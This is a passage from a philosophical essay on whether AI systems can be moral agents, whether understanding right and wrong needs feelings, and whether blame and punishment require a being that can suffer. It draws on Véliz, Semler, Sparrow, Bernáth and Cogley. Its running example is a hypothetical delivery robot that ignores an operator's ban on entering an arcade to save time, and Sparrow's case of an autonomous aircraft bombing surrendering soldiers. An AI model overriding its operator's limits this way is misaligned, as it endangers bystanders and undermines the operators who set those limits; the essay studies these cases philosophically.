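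A body also supplies evidence about whose act something was. Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) found in an experiment with faces, *The right face at the wrong place*, that people very confidently rejected the outcome they wanted if they had reached it through a wrong movement. People evidently judge whether a choice was theirs partly by what their bodies did. A robot could similarly compare the commands it sent to its wheels with how the wheels turned. Engineers could test this by steering the robot into the arcade against its own commands and then asking whether it had meant to go in. This check needs no introspection on activations, and it would probably be more reliable for telling a push from a decision than the sense of ownership that Lindsey fooled.

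A record of the robot's predictions would also help. The tests with weights, planted words and hints do not compare a model's report of what it expected with what it actually expected. In the case of the pedestrian in the arcade, that comparison could determine how serious the complaint against the robot is. The engineers would need to save the planner's forecast before the robot moved off, then compare it with the robot's account of what it foresaw.

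## Whether understanding right and wrong requires intelligence, feelings or both

A delivery robot might report its options, forecast and reasons perfectly without understanding what is wrong with driving into a crowd. A more intelligent robot might not understand this either, since an agent can be very good at solving problems without being answerable for what it does.

### Why intelligence is not enough

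A toddler who wants a biscuit may push a chair to the cupboard, climb up and pull down the tin. The plan is clever, but if the tin lands on her baby brother, nobody would blame her. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, says that toddlers can act but are not moral agents, because they lack moral concepts such as wrongness.

The ability to feel is not enough to make an agent answerable either, as the trial of an animal shows. In 1386 a court in Falaise, France, tried a sow that had killed a child by tearing its face and arms. The court sentenced her to be mutilated in the head and forelegs and then hanged, according to European Review of Books' *The art of losing*. Pigs are intelligent and feel pain, but the trial now seems absurd because the sow could not have understood what she had done wrong.

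A chess program is far better than a toddler or a pig at predicting the consequences of its moves, but Véliz (2021) points out in *Moral zombies* that it can't object to what it does. A program that thought chess was frivolous and could act on that opinion could at least shut itself off in protest. Véliz also cites Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could be combined with more or less any final goal. If that is right, a robot could become much better at delivering parcels without coming to care about anyone in its way.

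Some intelligent machines seem to understand what they are doing, at least in a narrow field. *Meta-ethics and AI* (Lu, 2026) compares Deep Blue with AlphaGo, a program that beat the best human players of the board game Go. Deep Blue won at chess by searching through enormous numbers of positions and scoring them by rules that people had designed. AlphaGo and its successors found new strategies, which professional players then studied, so people were more willing to say that these programs understood the game. Lu thinks we could one day have similar grounds for saying that a machine has a morality of its own. The machine would have to work out moral principles for itself, intend to follow them, and revise them when they conflicted. AlphaGo understands only how to win at Go, and its understanding doesn't extend to moral questions such as whether to let a child win.

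Semler's account suggests that an agent also needs moral concepts, which means it can apply ideas such as wrongness and pain correctly, even in unfamiliar cases. It must be responsive to moral reasons, as Fischer and Ravizza also require. Finally, it needs moral understanding, a grasp of why an act is wrong, because someone could follow a moral rulebook without understanding any of it.

These abilities all require intelligence, since an agent must be able to foresee a collision to treat it as a reason against taking a route. Semler also considers access consciousness clearly necessary. Philosophers disagree about whether the agent must also feel anything.

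### Véliz on moral zombies

Véliz applies the idea of a philosophical zombie to ethics. Her "moral zombies" give to charity or betray their friends just as we do, but without any guilt or sympathy. She thinks algorithms are partly like this, because they make decisions that help or harm people and feel nothing. We can set out her main argument as follows:

1. A moral agent must be able to act for moral reasons.
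2. An agent can act for moral reasons only if it values something, such as another person's comfort.
3. An agent that feels nothing cannot value anything.
4. Algorithms feel nothing.
5. Therefore, algorithms are not moral agents.

In one of Véliz's examples, a robot sees someone struggling with heavy shopping and offers to carry it. Véliz says the robot helps only because it has an instruction to, not because the person's arms ache. It does not want to relieve the person and has no idea what aching arms feel like. At most, she says, a machine's "values" are items on a list, perhaps with a numerical weight for each. This is a fair description of how the delivery robot stored the ban on the arcade.

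Véliz admits she cannot prove that algorithms feel nothing, but says the same is true of rocks. Her more controversial premise is that an agent without feelings can't value anything. She quotes David Shoemaker, who wrote that an agent unable to feel would find all its options on an equal footing. That claim is false if it means only that the agent could not rank its options, because chess programs rank moves. If it means that none of the options would matter to the agent, it restates the premise without supporting it.

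Her account of how people make moral decisions gives her better support. Before we do something, we imagine the pain or pleasure it may cause. When we realise that we might badly injure someone, we may flinch as we remember what physical pain is like, and this helps to stop us.

Feelings can also lead people to change their goals. A reviewer suggested to Véliz that genetics and culture program people too. She answered that someone with a religious upbringing may change the course of her life because she feels dissatisfied, whereas an algorithm has no such feeling to help it modify its programming. The uneasy mercenary in Hakli and Mäkelä's example changed similarly. But this describes how people revise their values, and an engineer might find another way for a machine to detect conflicts between its goals.

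Véliz also wrote that nobody can persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons, meaning in particular that no reason could make it give up the goal it was programmed for. The broader claim is less convincing now that people often get language models to change their answers by arguing with them, though a model that changes an answer has not necessarily given up its programmed goal.

Her greatest worry is that treating algorithms as moral agents may, in practice, let the people who design and use them escape blame for the harm they cause. This is a good reason to be careful about calling a machine responsible, but it isn't evidence about what a machine could understand.

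### Killer robots and the right reasons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser (2015) made two related arguments about autonomous weapons, which choose their own targets. Their argument about rules, in the version given by Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots* (2015), has two premises:

1. An autonomous weapon can exercise moral judgement only if people can reduce moral judgement to a complete list of principles.
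2. People cannot reduce it to such a list.
3. Therefore, an autonomous weapon cannot exercise moral judgement.

The premise that no list of rules could be complete comes from philosophers such as John McDowell, who wrote that cases would always turn up in which applying the rules mechanically seemed wrong. In Véliz's example, a programmer who wants an algorithm to avoid causing suffering might tell it not to make people cry. This works until the algorithm has to deal with a child who needs a vaccination. The programmer can add an exception for vaccinations, but then some other case will need an exception too.

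The other premise, that someone must write down a machine's principles, is less plausible than it once was. Philosophical Disquisitions objects that a machine can infer its own principles from a large set of sample cases, and most modern AI systems do learn from examples. But this doesn't guarantee good judgement, because a system can learn the wrong thing. One that learned to avoid tears would also have trouble with the vaccination.

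This argument also gives little support to the view that moral judgement requires feeling. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser mention phenomenal consciousness as just one thing that judgement might need. The others are practical wisdom and the ability to adjust principles and particular judgements until they fit together. Semler replies that if morality can't be codified, the problem is how people program machines, not the machines' lack of consciousness.

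They intended their other argument to apply even to machines that decide as well as people do, as *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, a short paper written in reply, explains. Philosophical Disquisitions imagines a soldier with sound moral judgement who nevertheless picks the wrong target 20 per cent of the time, and a machine that does so only 5 per cent of the time. For Purves, Jenkins and Strawser, there would still be something wrong with using the machine:

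1. To act for a reason, an agent must have attitudes such as beliefs and desires, or must take some fact to count in favour of the act.
2. Machines cannot have such attitudes.
3. Therefore, machines cannot act for reasons, including the right ones.
4. An agent that decides whether people live or die ought to act for the right reasons.
5. Therefore, there is a moral objection to letting machines make these decisions, even if they would decide as well as people.

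Some critics of autonomous weapons compare such a weapon to a sociopathic soldier who follows the rules of war but is unmoved by the moral reasons behind them. Most of us would feel uneasy about sending him to fight. These critics accept that their objection might be outweighed if the weapon behaved much better than human soldiers.

If machines can't act for reasons, the delivery robot had no reason, good or bad, for entering the arcade, and blaming it would make no more sense than blaming a roof tile. But the example of the sociopathic soldier doesn't help show that machines can't act for reasons, because the soldier has beliefs and desires and acts on them. It shows at most that we care about people's motives. Whether a machine can have beliefs and desires depends on what these are, and Dennett was willing to attribute both to Deep Blue.

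### Semler's case for moral agency without feeling

Semler imagines engineers who can give a robot any ability except phenomenal consciousness. She asks whether they could make it a moral agent, meaning one that can act for moral reasons and be morally responsible for what it does. She argues that they could, because none of the main abilities it would need has to involve experience.

She first argues that acting intentionally requires states such as beliefs, desires and intentions. Someone who packs her passport for a trip to Zurich believes that Switzerland is a country, but believing this does not feel like anything. The main theories define belief by what it represents, by the pattern of behaviour it fits or by its causes and effects, and none of these definitions includes experience. Likewise, someone who intends to raise her arm may feel its weight, but that feeling is not part of the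 intention.

Desires are harder to separate from feelings, because wanting something often feels like something. In Semler's example, Thea wants a marker so that she can write on a whiteboard, and wants to write on it to share her knowledge. She can want both without feeling anything. If satisfying a desire causes pleasure, the desire and the pleasure must be different things, which is a problem for philosophers who define desire by that pleasure.

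But Thea is conscious, so Véliz could say that her unfelt desires count as desires only because they are connected to things she does feel, such as the pleasure of teaching. Semler replies that even if Thea's desires end in some felt fulfilment, it is unclear whether the feeling is part of her wanting the marker. This reply is persuasive if we accept the theory Semler favours, that a desire is whatever combines with beliefs to produce action. A philosopher who thinks that wanting must ultimately depend on feeling will not accept it.

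On moral concepts, Semler agrees that an agent that has never felt pain lacks part of the concept of pain. But she thinks it could still know that people in pain want the pain to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain affects what people do. We rely on this kind of knowledge when somebody else is in pain, and Semler thinks it is enough to let an agent know its obligations.

Raffaele Rodogno argues that nobody can fully grasp wrongness without moral emotions. He compares wrongness to the colour red. A blind woman with a device that identifies the colour of whatever she touches could make most of the inferences that sighted people make. But she would not grasp the connections between colours and moods, because these depend on what colours look like. Semler answers that the woman still has the concept of red. She can also learn that blue makes people feel calm, and even how it affects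 the brain.

Joel Parthemore and Blay Whitby (2012), in *Moral Agency, Moral Responsibility, and Artefacts*, hold that having any concept requires some consciousness. But they describe conscious thought mainly as systematically structured thought that the agent controls. Semler also thinks concepts may need such structure. For example, an agent that can think that dogs are cute and cats are scary should also be able to think that cats are cute and dogs are scary. A machine might do this without experiencing anything, so the two sides may disagree less about concepts than they seem to. They do disagree about moral agency, because Parthemore and Whitby also require moral agents to be alive.

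Semler's example of responding to moral reasons closely resembles the arcade case. Aleks can take a quick path home and injure a bystander, or take a slower path and injure nobody. To respond to moral reasons, he has to notice that the injury matters morally, count it as a reason against the quick path, and be able to change his route because of it. People often notice pain through sympathy, but a robot could learn of it from a description or from signs in the injured person's body. If the robot wanted to do what was right and believed the slower path was right, it could take that path for a moral reason.

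According to Véliz, an agent must also feel moved by moral reasons. Semler replies that people can follow their reasoning even when they don't feel moved to, or when their feelings oppose it. Feelings can also make people behave worse. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that unmanned weapons might act more ethically than soldiers because the weapons do not feel fear or frustration.

Semler's reply on motivation is similar. Véliz follows the philosopher David Hume, who thought that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act morally. Semler can accept this, since she thinks a robot could also have desires, including a desire that other people be well off. She notes that most philosophers reject the idea that people help others only for the pleasure of it. If people can do the right thing because it is right, without seeking a good feeling, it is at least less obvious that a moral agent needs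 such feelings to motivate it.

### A test of moral understanding

Semler explains moral understanding using six abilities that the philosopher Alison Hills listed in 2009. In the table, the act is the trip through the arcade, and the reason it was wrong is that shoppers could get hurt.

| Ability | What the delivery robot would have to do |
|---|---|
| Follow someone else's explanation of why the act is wrong | Follow the operator's explanation that the trip put shoppers in danger |
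| Explain it in one's own words | Give the explanation without repeating the operator's phrases |
| Draw the conclusion from the reason | Conclude that the trip was wrong, or probably wrong, from the fact that shoppers could get hurt |
| Draw a similar conclusion from a similar reason | Conclude that it would be wrong to speed across a playground where children could get hurt |
| Give the right reason for the conclusion | When told only that the trip was wrong, say that it endangered shoppers, not that it used too much battery power |
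| Give the right reason for a similar conclusion | When told only that it would be wrong to park across a hospital entrance, say that an ambulance might not get through |

None of these abilities seems to require feeling. The similar cases are particularly useful because they make it harder for the robot to pass by repeating what someone told it.

Current language models could probably do most of this in conversation. But in her doctoral thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency*, which Véliz and Hills supervised, Semler (2025) concludes that existing AI systems lack moral understanding. She also argues that they lack mental states and do not respond to moral reasons in the way responsible agents must. So she agrees with Véliz that present machines are not moral agents, but disagrees about whether consciousness is what they lack.

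The conclusion about responsiveness might need some revision, since the later experiment by Gurnee and colleagues gave some evidence that a model can be sensitive to moral considerations. But even a robot with moral understanding would have to use that understanding when choosing its route. Its language model could pass all of Hills's tests while its planner ignored shoppers.

Paulina Sliwa objects that accounts like Hills's confuse having moral understanding with being able to express it. People sometimes know that something is wrong but can't say why, and Sliwa thinks their feelings can help them see that it is wrong. She also accepts that there are several ways to gain moral understanding, and Semler concludes that an agent without feelings could use the ones that don't depend on feelings. It might need them more, because it couldn't rely on unease to notice when its reasoning had gone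 wrong.

### Whether a little pain and pleasure is necessary

Véliz thinks we can understand kinds of pain we have never felt, as long as we have some sense of what pleasure and pain are like, because we can then imagine other experiences. Someone who has never given birth can still sympathise with a woman in labour.

Semler doubts that people really understand others by extending their own experience. Mel has been sad, but she would be wrong to think this lets her understand severe depression, and a depressed person could fairly criticise her for saying so. Someone who has never been a refugee can still see that being one matters morally. If men had to experience the problems women face at work to understand them, they would have too easy an excuse for ignoring them. We can know that it is wrong to make an octopus suffer even though we cannot imagine what its suffering is like.

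These examples show that we can understand the moral importance of an experience without having had it. But all the people in them have felt something bad, as Semler herself points out. Perhaps we believe that octopus suffering matters because we know what our own suffering is like, even if we know nothing about an octopus's.

Semler therefore challenges her opponents to explain why knowing that pain is bad is not enough for an agent that has never felt any. They must also explain how feeling some pain would help the agent understand morality in general, including wrongs that have little to do with pain.

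One possible answer to the first part of the challenge is that people know directly that pain is bad, while a robot would have to take our word for it. The delivery robot can say that it should have avoided the arcade because a shopper might break an arm, and that breaking an arm is bad because it hurts. If we then ask what is bad about hurting, a person has no further argument to give but has at least felt pain. The robot would have to say that people try to avoid pain and agree that it is bad.

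An agent that has never felt a kind of suffering understands it less fully, but may be no less to blame for causing it. Suppose a chemist warns a factory worker that a gas causes terrible suffering, unlike anything he has ever felt. If he releases it into the street anyway, we would not excuse him on the grounds that he had only her word for it. This suggests that an agent can know enough to be blamed without knowing exactly what its victims will feel. The example doesn't settle the question for a machine that feels nothing, because the worker has suffered in other ways.

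Nobody can test the claim directly because, as Semler admits, no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness. She accepts that this makes her argument partly speculative, and concludes only that those who think consciousness is necessary have to explain why. She also accepts that her argument will not convince philosophers who explain responsibility itself through emotions. They disagree with her about whether an agent must be able to suffer or feel guilt for blame to make sense, and that disagreement would remain even if a robot fully understood that it had done wrong.

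### Psychopaths as the nearest human case

Psychopaths may be as close as people come to Semler's imagined robot. They often have cognitive empathy, the ability to understand what other people think and feel, but very little affective empathy, the ability to share those feelings. They also show little guilt or remorse, and some are highly intelligent. Véliz takes them as evidence that intelligence does not produce moral agency. In her view, they can report what others consider wrong but have no moral convictions themselves.

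Psychologists have tested offenders' understanding of right and wrong by asking them to distinguish moral rules from conventional ones. Hitting another child is wrong even if the teacher allows it, whereas talking in class is usually wrong only because a rule forbids it. We could put similar questions to the delivery robot. If the operator lifted the ban on entering the arcade, the robot could reasonably think it was allowed in. But if it also thought the operator could make knocking people down all right, it would be treating all wrongs as breaches of the operator's rules.

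James Blair (1995) compared ten psychopaths with ten offenders who were not psychopaths. The non-psychopaths distinguished moral rules from conventional ones, but the psychopaths treated conventional rules as if they were moral. Blair had expected the reverse, that they would treat moral rules as conventions. The psychopaths were also much less likely to mention the victim's welfare when they explained why something was wrong. They may have condemned everything in order to seem reformed. If so, their answers would be weak evidence of whether they could tell the difference.

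Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl (2012) asked 109 imprisoned offenders with varying degrees of psychopathy to pick out the moral wrongs from a list of acts. They told the offenders how many there were, so that nobody could do well by condemning every act. An offender's total psychopathy score did not predict how well he performed, but intelligence and some components of psychopathy did. The researchers concluded that there was not enough evidence to say that psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong.

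The later study is much larger and addresses the most obvious weakness in the earlier one, so it should probably count for more. But it measured whether offenders could sort acts correctly, which someone might do by knowing what other people think. Blair's finding about victims may be closer to what we mean by understanding, because it concerns the reasons people gave. That is uncertain too, since an offender might know that an act is wrong because it hurts the victim but not think this worth mentioning.

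Semler suggests that psychopaths may be moral agents who behave badly. They might understand moral concepts but choose not to act on them, or lack the motivation to do so. She also suggests that they may not be moral agents, but for reasons other than their lack of sympathy. She cites Paul Litton's work on their difficulty governing themselves rationally, which might also make them less responsive to reasons.

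Legal scholars disagree about whether psychopaths should be held criminally responsible, and European Review of Books contrasts two of their positions. Stephen Morse argued in 2008 that someone who is incapable of moral understanding, and so does not respond to moral reasons, should not be held criminally responsible. Litton argued in 2013 that being rational about means and ends is enough for responsibility, even if a person does not respond to moral reasons.

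Litton's position fits the M'Naghten rule as English courts apply it, because an accused person who knew what he was doing and knew it was against the law cannot use the rule as a defence. A person who cares nothing for others can still obey the law to stay out of prison. On this view, a robot that planned well and knew the law might meet the mental requirement for criminal responsibility if its goals gave it some reason to obey. Morse's position would exclude the robot if it could not understand why hurting people is wrong.

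Morse's position seems better suited to moral blame. When we blame someone for an injury, we usually complain that he gave too little weight to the person he hurt. It is unfair to demand more of an agent that cannot understand why that person matters. Litton's position may be enough for a system of rules and penalties, which can work on people who obey only out of self-interest.

None of this is direct evidence about a machine without feelings, because psychopaths can feel anger, boredom, pleasure and pain. Véliz therefore says they are not counterexamples to her view that moral agency requires the ability to feel pleasure and pain. She does not claim that this ability is sufficient, and thinks that emotions such as guilt and compassion may also be needed. She also cites a study that found a link between higher pain tolerance and greater callousness, which might mean that people who feel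 less pain take less notice of it in others.

The comparison between psychopaths and robots is therefore weak whether or not psychopaths can understand right and wrong. If they can, it may be because they know what it is like to be hurt, which a delivery robot does not. If they can't, their other difficulties may be the reason, and an engineer might be able to build a robot without those difficulties.

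## Whether blame and punishment require an agent that can suffer

Suppose the delivery robot understands exactly what it did wrong. It agrees that the shoppers' safety mattered more than three minutes, and it can apply the lesson to playgrounds and hospital entrances. The operator reproaches it and takes it off the road for a week. If the robot feels nothing, neither the reproach nor the week will hurt it, and some philosophers conclude that it was never a proper target for either. We can put their argument in four steps:

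1. An agent is morally responsible for a wrong only if it is, at least in principle, a fit target of blame and punishment.
2. Blame and punishment work by making their target suffer.
3. A machine without feelings cannot suffer.
4. Therefore, a machine without feelings cannot be morally responsible.

### Putting a machine on trial

In *Killer robots*, Sparrow (2007) reaches this argument by elimination. He imagines an aircraft controlled by an AI that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have signalled that they want to surrender. Its programmers may have warned the army that it could attack the wrong targets, and they cannot predict the choices it makes after learning from experience. The commanding officer sent it out, but the orders did not determine whom it would attack. Sparrow therefore considers trying the machine itself for a war crime, and asks how anyone could punish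 it.

Sparrow seriously considers several ways to punish an intelligent robot. It would probably have internal states that work like desires, which we could frustrate. If it earned wages to spend on projects of its own, the army could dock them. For worse offences, the army could lock it up, send electric shocks through the sensors that detect damage, or destroy it. He thinks these measures might satisfy a wish for revenge, but they would not be punishment unless the machine suffered in a way that we found morally compelling. Saying that its gears needed oil or that it had missed its online chess would not satisfy a victim's relative who asked whether it had suffered enough.

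Sparrow adds a test of whether we have really punished an aircraft. If we had, and later discovered that a different one dropped the bomb, we would feel that we had seriously wronged the first and owed it compensation. A machine that we could wrong in this way would be a moral person, and we would no longer gain anything by sending it to war instead of a soldier.

He compares such weapons to child soldiers. Children make many of their own decisions, so their commanders do not fully control them. But it is not appropriate to punish the children either, because they cannot grasp the full moral significance of what they do, or how the punishment is connected to it. Children can suffer, so the comparison shows that the capacity to suffer is not enough to make an agent fit for punishment. It also suggests that understanding matters a great deal, and a robot that fully understood the wrong it did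 would not have the children's excuse.

In *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, Himma reaches a similar conclusion but bases it on different feelings. Moral agents must be able to choose freely and to know right from wrong, and Himma thinks both abilities require consciousness. Himma also holds that it is rational to praise, reward, censure or punish only beings that can experience states such as pride and shame. This requirement differs from Sparrow's because a robot could suffer physical pain without being able to feel shame, and censuring it would still be irrational by Himma's standard.

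### An offender who admits everything and feels nothing

Bernáth (2021), in *Can Autonomous Agents Without Phenomenal Consciousness Be Morally Responsible?*, defends the argument by saying that its first premise requires blame and punishment to be possible only in principle. This is his answer to two apparent counterexamples, a murderer whom nobody suspects and one who died before his trial, both of whom are still responsible. Somebody who knew about the first murder could have blamed the murderer, and somebody could have punished the second murderer while he was alive. He thinks neither would be possible with a machine without feelings.

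He also holds that blame is either a mild punishment or an attitude that comes with a readiness to punish, and that anyone who blames a wrongdoer would at least prefer her to feel remorse.

To support the second premise, Bernáth asks you to imagine blaming a woman who says she knows you blame her and have good reason to be angry. She sees that she should have acted differently and promises to do better, but she feels nothing. Bernáth expects you to be baffled. If the wrong was ordinary, you would wonder whether blaming her had any point, since explaining why her act was unacceptable would apparently have been enough. If it was evil, you would stay angry and still want her to feel worse. He thinks we react this way whatever moral theory we hold, so anyone who denies that blame aims at painful emotions needs a strong argument.

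Bernáth is probably right about how we would react, but that supports his conclusion less than he thinks. If you stay angry with the woman who did something evil, her lack of feeling hasn't persuaded you that she wasn't responsible. In the ordinary case, you may drop the reproach because she has already given you most of what you wanted from it. Unlike a roof tile, she can admit that she was at fault and promise not to do it again, and she has done both.

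We may also be baffled because we use people's feelings as evidence. When someone admits a wrong without any discomfort, we suspect that she doesn't mean it and doubt that she will keep her promise. We couldn't tell from the delivery robot's lack of discomfort whether it would stay out of the arcade, and we would do better to inspect its planner.

Bernáth could reply that the woman can presumably feel guilt but doesn't this time. We would then have to imagine that she has never been able to feel it, which makes her much like a psychopath, and people already disagree about whether psychopaths are responsible. His example shows that we usually want wrongdoers to feel bad, but it doesn't settle whether someone who can't feel bad might still be responsible.

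### Pain or loss

A punishment must do some harm. A court that condemned a burglar but sentenced him to a free holiday would not be punishing him. According to the second premise, the harm must be suffering, but it might instead be the loss of something the offender has or wants, such as money or freedom.

Suppose a prisoner has no friends outside, likes regular meals and is content for all four years of his sentence. Most people would say that he had served it, and nobody would make him serve longer for having been content. Yet if punishment has to hurt, the state failed to punish him. The legal scholar Adam Kolber has argued that experience affects how severe a punishment is. If one offender finds a prison term a torment and another finds it tolerable, the first receives the harsher punishment even though their cells are identical. We can accept this and still say that the contented prisoner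 received some punishment, because he lost four years of freedom.

Someone who is happy while being punished also raises a difficulty for Sparrow's test. If he turned out to be innocent, the state would owe him compensation even though he had been happy. So the test seems to show whether an agent has rights that we can violate, which may not be the same as whether it suffered. Bernáth says the connection between consciousness and moral rights is less clear than the one between consciousness and responsibility.

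Even a prisoner who is content in prison is able to suffer, but a company is not. Simmler and Markwalder point out in *Guilty Robots?* (2018) that most Western legal systems hold companies criminally responsible, though Germany holds them responsible only for lesser offences outside the criminal code. A company does not feel a fine as a personal misfortune, so punishing companies would be pointless if an offender had to feel its punishment.

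One might object that a company consists of people who can feel, and Bernáth finds it plausible that a group can be responsible only if its members are conscious. When a court fines a chemical firm for poisoning a river, the shareholders lose money and the managers may worry. But the court did not convict the shareholders, and many of them may never notice the loss. The company therefore seems to be a real example of a punished agent without feelings of its own, although it doesn't show that punishment would make sense if nobody connected with the offender could feel anything. If a delivery robot were taken out of service for a week as punishment, its operator would probably regret it more than the robot would, and one could then say that the operator bore the penalty.

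Frustrating a robot's goal might be a loss to the robot itself. Suppose its goal is to complete deliveries, and it plans its whole day around them. If it spends a week in the depot, it completes fewer, so the week went badly by its own standard. Bernáth doubts that this matters, because he finds it hard to see why fulfilling a preference would be good if it was never satisfying for anyone. But people care about things they will never experience. A dying novelist may want her last book to be published, and a publisher who destroys the manuscript after her death seems to have frustrated a wish that mattered to her.

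However, the novelist did feel things while she was alive, and her wishes may matter for that reason. If frustrating a goal always harmed whatever had the goal, opening a window would harm a thermostat. The delivery robot is more complicated, since it represents its goal and gives up other things to achieve it, but it isn't obvious why complexity alone would make missing a target bad for the robot. It seems safest to say that setting back the robot's goals is enough for a sanction. Whether it is enough for punishment depends on whether we think the robot can be worse off without feeling worse, which philosophers dispute even for people.

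### What punishment is for

People punish for several purposes, some of which more clearly require an offender that can feel. Sparrow says in a note that retribution seems to require suffering and that deterrence suggests the same requirement. Rehabilitation may or may not require it, depending on what it takes to change an offender's motives.

Retributivists believe that wrongdoers deserve punishment, whether or not it does any good. If wrongdoers deserve to suffer, a machine without feelings can never get what it deserves. Some retributivists say instead that an offender takes an unfair advantage over people who keep the rules, and that punishment removes it. The delivery robot gained three minutes by ignoring a ban that other robots obeyed. The operator could cancel this gain by refusing to count the delivery, even if the robot felt nothing. But that would be a poor response to the pedestrian,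 whose objection is not about the three minutes.

When a court sentences an offender, it tells the victim and the public that the act was wrong, and they can understand this whatever the offender feels. The philosopher Antony Duff thinks the court should also be communicating with the offender, in the hope that he will repent. A robot would have to understand the message, which the sow at Falaise could not, but it would have to feel something only if repentance requires remorse. Even with human offenders, the court needs a reason to add a penalty, because words alone can condemn. Hardship may make people take the words seriously and give them time to think about what they did, but a robot that took in the message immediately would not need the hardship or the time.

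Deterrence works on people largely through fear and the dislike of pain, which may be why Sparrow associates it with suffering. In principle, a penalty that only set back a machine's goals could also deter it. Whether punishing one machine would deter others is harder to assess. Shutting down one delivery robot would influence the rest of the fleet only if they learned of it and expected the same treatment.

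Reform requires the offender to change, and people often change because they feel guilty. An engineer can change a robot without making it feel anything, but simply overwriting the weight it gives the ban is correction, not punishment. Some philosophers who justify punishment as moral education want the offender to see for himself why the act was wrong. A robot might do this by working out from the pedestrian's injury that it should have given people more weight. This would require the understanding discussed in the previous section, but perhaps no feeling.

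Incapacitation prevents further offences directly. Locking the robot in a depot protects shoppers whether or not it feels or understands anything, just as clamping the wheels of a lorry with bad brakes does.

Incapacitation, deterrence and some kinds of reform can work on an offender that doesn't feel. But they don't require blame either, because an operator could use all of them on a machine that nobody considered guilty. Showing that penalties for robots would be useful is therefore not enough to refute Sparrow. Retribution and condemnation do presuppose a guilty offender, and they are the purposes of punishment for which feeling is hardest to leave out.

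### Deserving to feel guilty

Some philosophers make feeling part of blameworthiness. Andreas Carlsson holds that to be blameworthy is to deserve to feel guilty, and Randolph Clarke also connects blameworthiness with deserved guilt. Guilt is unpleasant, so this is a mild version of the idea that wrongdoers deserve to suffer. Its advantage over Sparrow's version is that nobody else has to do anything to the wrongdoer. A man who cheats his orphaned nephews deserves to feel guilty even if no one ever confronts him.

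This view excludes the delivery robot only if an agent cannot deserve what it is unable to have, which isn't obvious. We say that shameless people ought to be ashamed of themselves, and we don't usually take it back when we learn that they can't be. A defender could answer that even shameless people feel something, whereas the robot feels nothing. Madva distinguished Zed from a zombie on much the same grounds.

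Gunnar Björnsson and Kendy Hess argue that guilt need not be something an agent feels. They think a company can have a functional counterpart of guilt, a state that affects its behavior as guilt affects a person's. For example, a toy maker might discover that its paint has poisoned children. Because it had harmed them, it might admit this before anyone sued, pay for the children's treatment and change how it tests paint, even though its lawyers advised silence. Its directors might themselves feel guilty, but the company could keep to the new policy long after they had retired.

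If a robot had a counterpart of this kind, it is unclear what deserving it would mean. Since the state would not hurt, deserving it might be like deserving to hear the truth about oneself. But there would be less reason to worry about fairness. Watson was concerned that holding an agent accountable exposes it to adverse treatment. If we ask the robot only to acknowledge the wrong, make amends and change, it must be able to do these things, but it is hard to see how asking would be unjust to it. This blame is milder than the kind Carlsson and Clarke describe, and they could reasonably say that we are talking about something else.

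### Cogley's case for punishing robots

Cogley, in *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, answers Sparrow more directly. Cogley's future military robots feel neither pleasure nor pain. They respond to moral considerations, but only in the area they have trained for, much as AlphaGo can play only Go. Cogley thinks engineers will have to build such robots if they want machines that can work among people. Even a supermarket's self-checkout needs a human nearby to deal with unusual cases. A robot that handled such cases alone would sometimes make mistakes and would need to learn from people's criticism.

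Cogley calls the state that makes the robot learn "machine guilt". The robot represents that it has done wrong and how serious the wrong was, and it revises how it evaluates its possible actions as a result. In one version of Sparrow's bombing example, the aircraft attacks because enemy soldiers recently pretended to surrender and then killed the troops who accepted. Machine guilt would make the aircraft treat surrenders differently in future. Cogley suggests that engineers could train such a system on battlefield recordings and simulations that people had scored for how morally right the actions were, but he admits that robots like this are a long way off.

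Machine guilt involves less than the toy maker's guilt. A spelling checker could record an error, grade its seriousness and adjust itself. Cogley means moral errors, but a robot could meet his three conditions by learning which acts people rate badly, without understanding what is wrong with them. He agrees that human guilt also involves caring about having done wrong.

He argues that his robots would deserve blame because they would be suitable targets for it. When we blame someone, we judge that they acted wrongly and ask them to acknowledge it. His robots can act wrongly, and they can report that they are revising their evaluations in response to blame. This is a good reply to the claim that blaming a machine must be pointless. Bernáth would probably say that it leaves out the main aim of blame, which is to make the wrongdoer feel bad.

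Cogley concedes that punishment may by definition require harm. He therefore introduces "punishment*", which means doing to a robot the same sort of thing we do to people, such as disabling it in a way that expresses condemnation. He also asks why we want to harm the people we punish. One possible answer is that they need the pain of guilt in order to improve. If robots can improve without pain, he says, that is better, and punishing* them is easier to justify than punishing people. Another answer is that we enjoy hurting wrongdoers, in which case Cogley thinks we should question that desire rather than the robots. He adds that if punishing* robots turns out to be unreasonable, we should examine closely whether punishing people is reasonable.

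Cogley's argument is a useful challenge to Sparrow, but it doesn't address every possible reply. A retributivist claims that wrongdoers deserve to suffer, not that we enjoy watching them suffer. There may be good objections to that claim, but Cogley has not refuted it by calling the desire to watch wrongdoers suffer sadistic.

Cogley himself raises a more practical difficulty. Engineers could design a robot to revise its evaluations as soon as somebody told it that it had acted wrongly, and then nobody would need to punish* it. They would seem to have little reason to design it any other way. If the delivery robot learned as well from a message as from a week in the depot, keeping it there would only delay deliveries. Destroying a robot would teach it nothing, though other robots might learn from its example.

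Cogley answers that punishing* robots would also show our enemies that we take their deaths seriously. Sparrow thinks the least we owe them is for somebody to accept responsibility. But here the army would be the one accepting it, and it could show that it takes the deaths seriously by compensating the families and grounding the fleet. Whether punishing* the robot would satisfy the families depends partly on what people want when a machine does harm.

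Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller propose avoiding punishment altogether by treating autonomous weapons as engineered products. If engineers properly build a bridge to withstand the worst rain in 500 years and it collapses in the worst rain in 1,000, nobody is to blame. Cogley accepts this for simpler weapons. He objects that we could apply the same reasoning to soldiers whose training had made them safer than earlier soldiers, yet we would still want to know whether one who committed a war crime deserved blame. The objection is persuasive if the robot resembles the soldier in the ways that matter for blame, which Sparrow disputes.

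### Guilt as something people attribute

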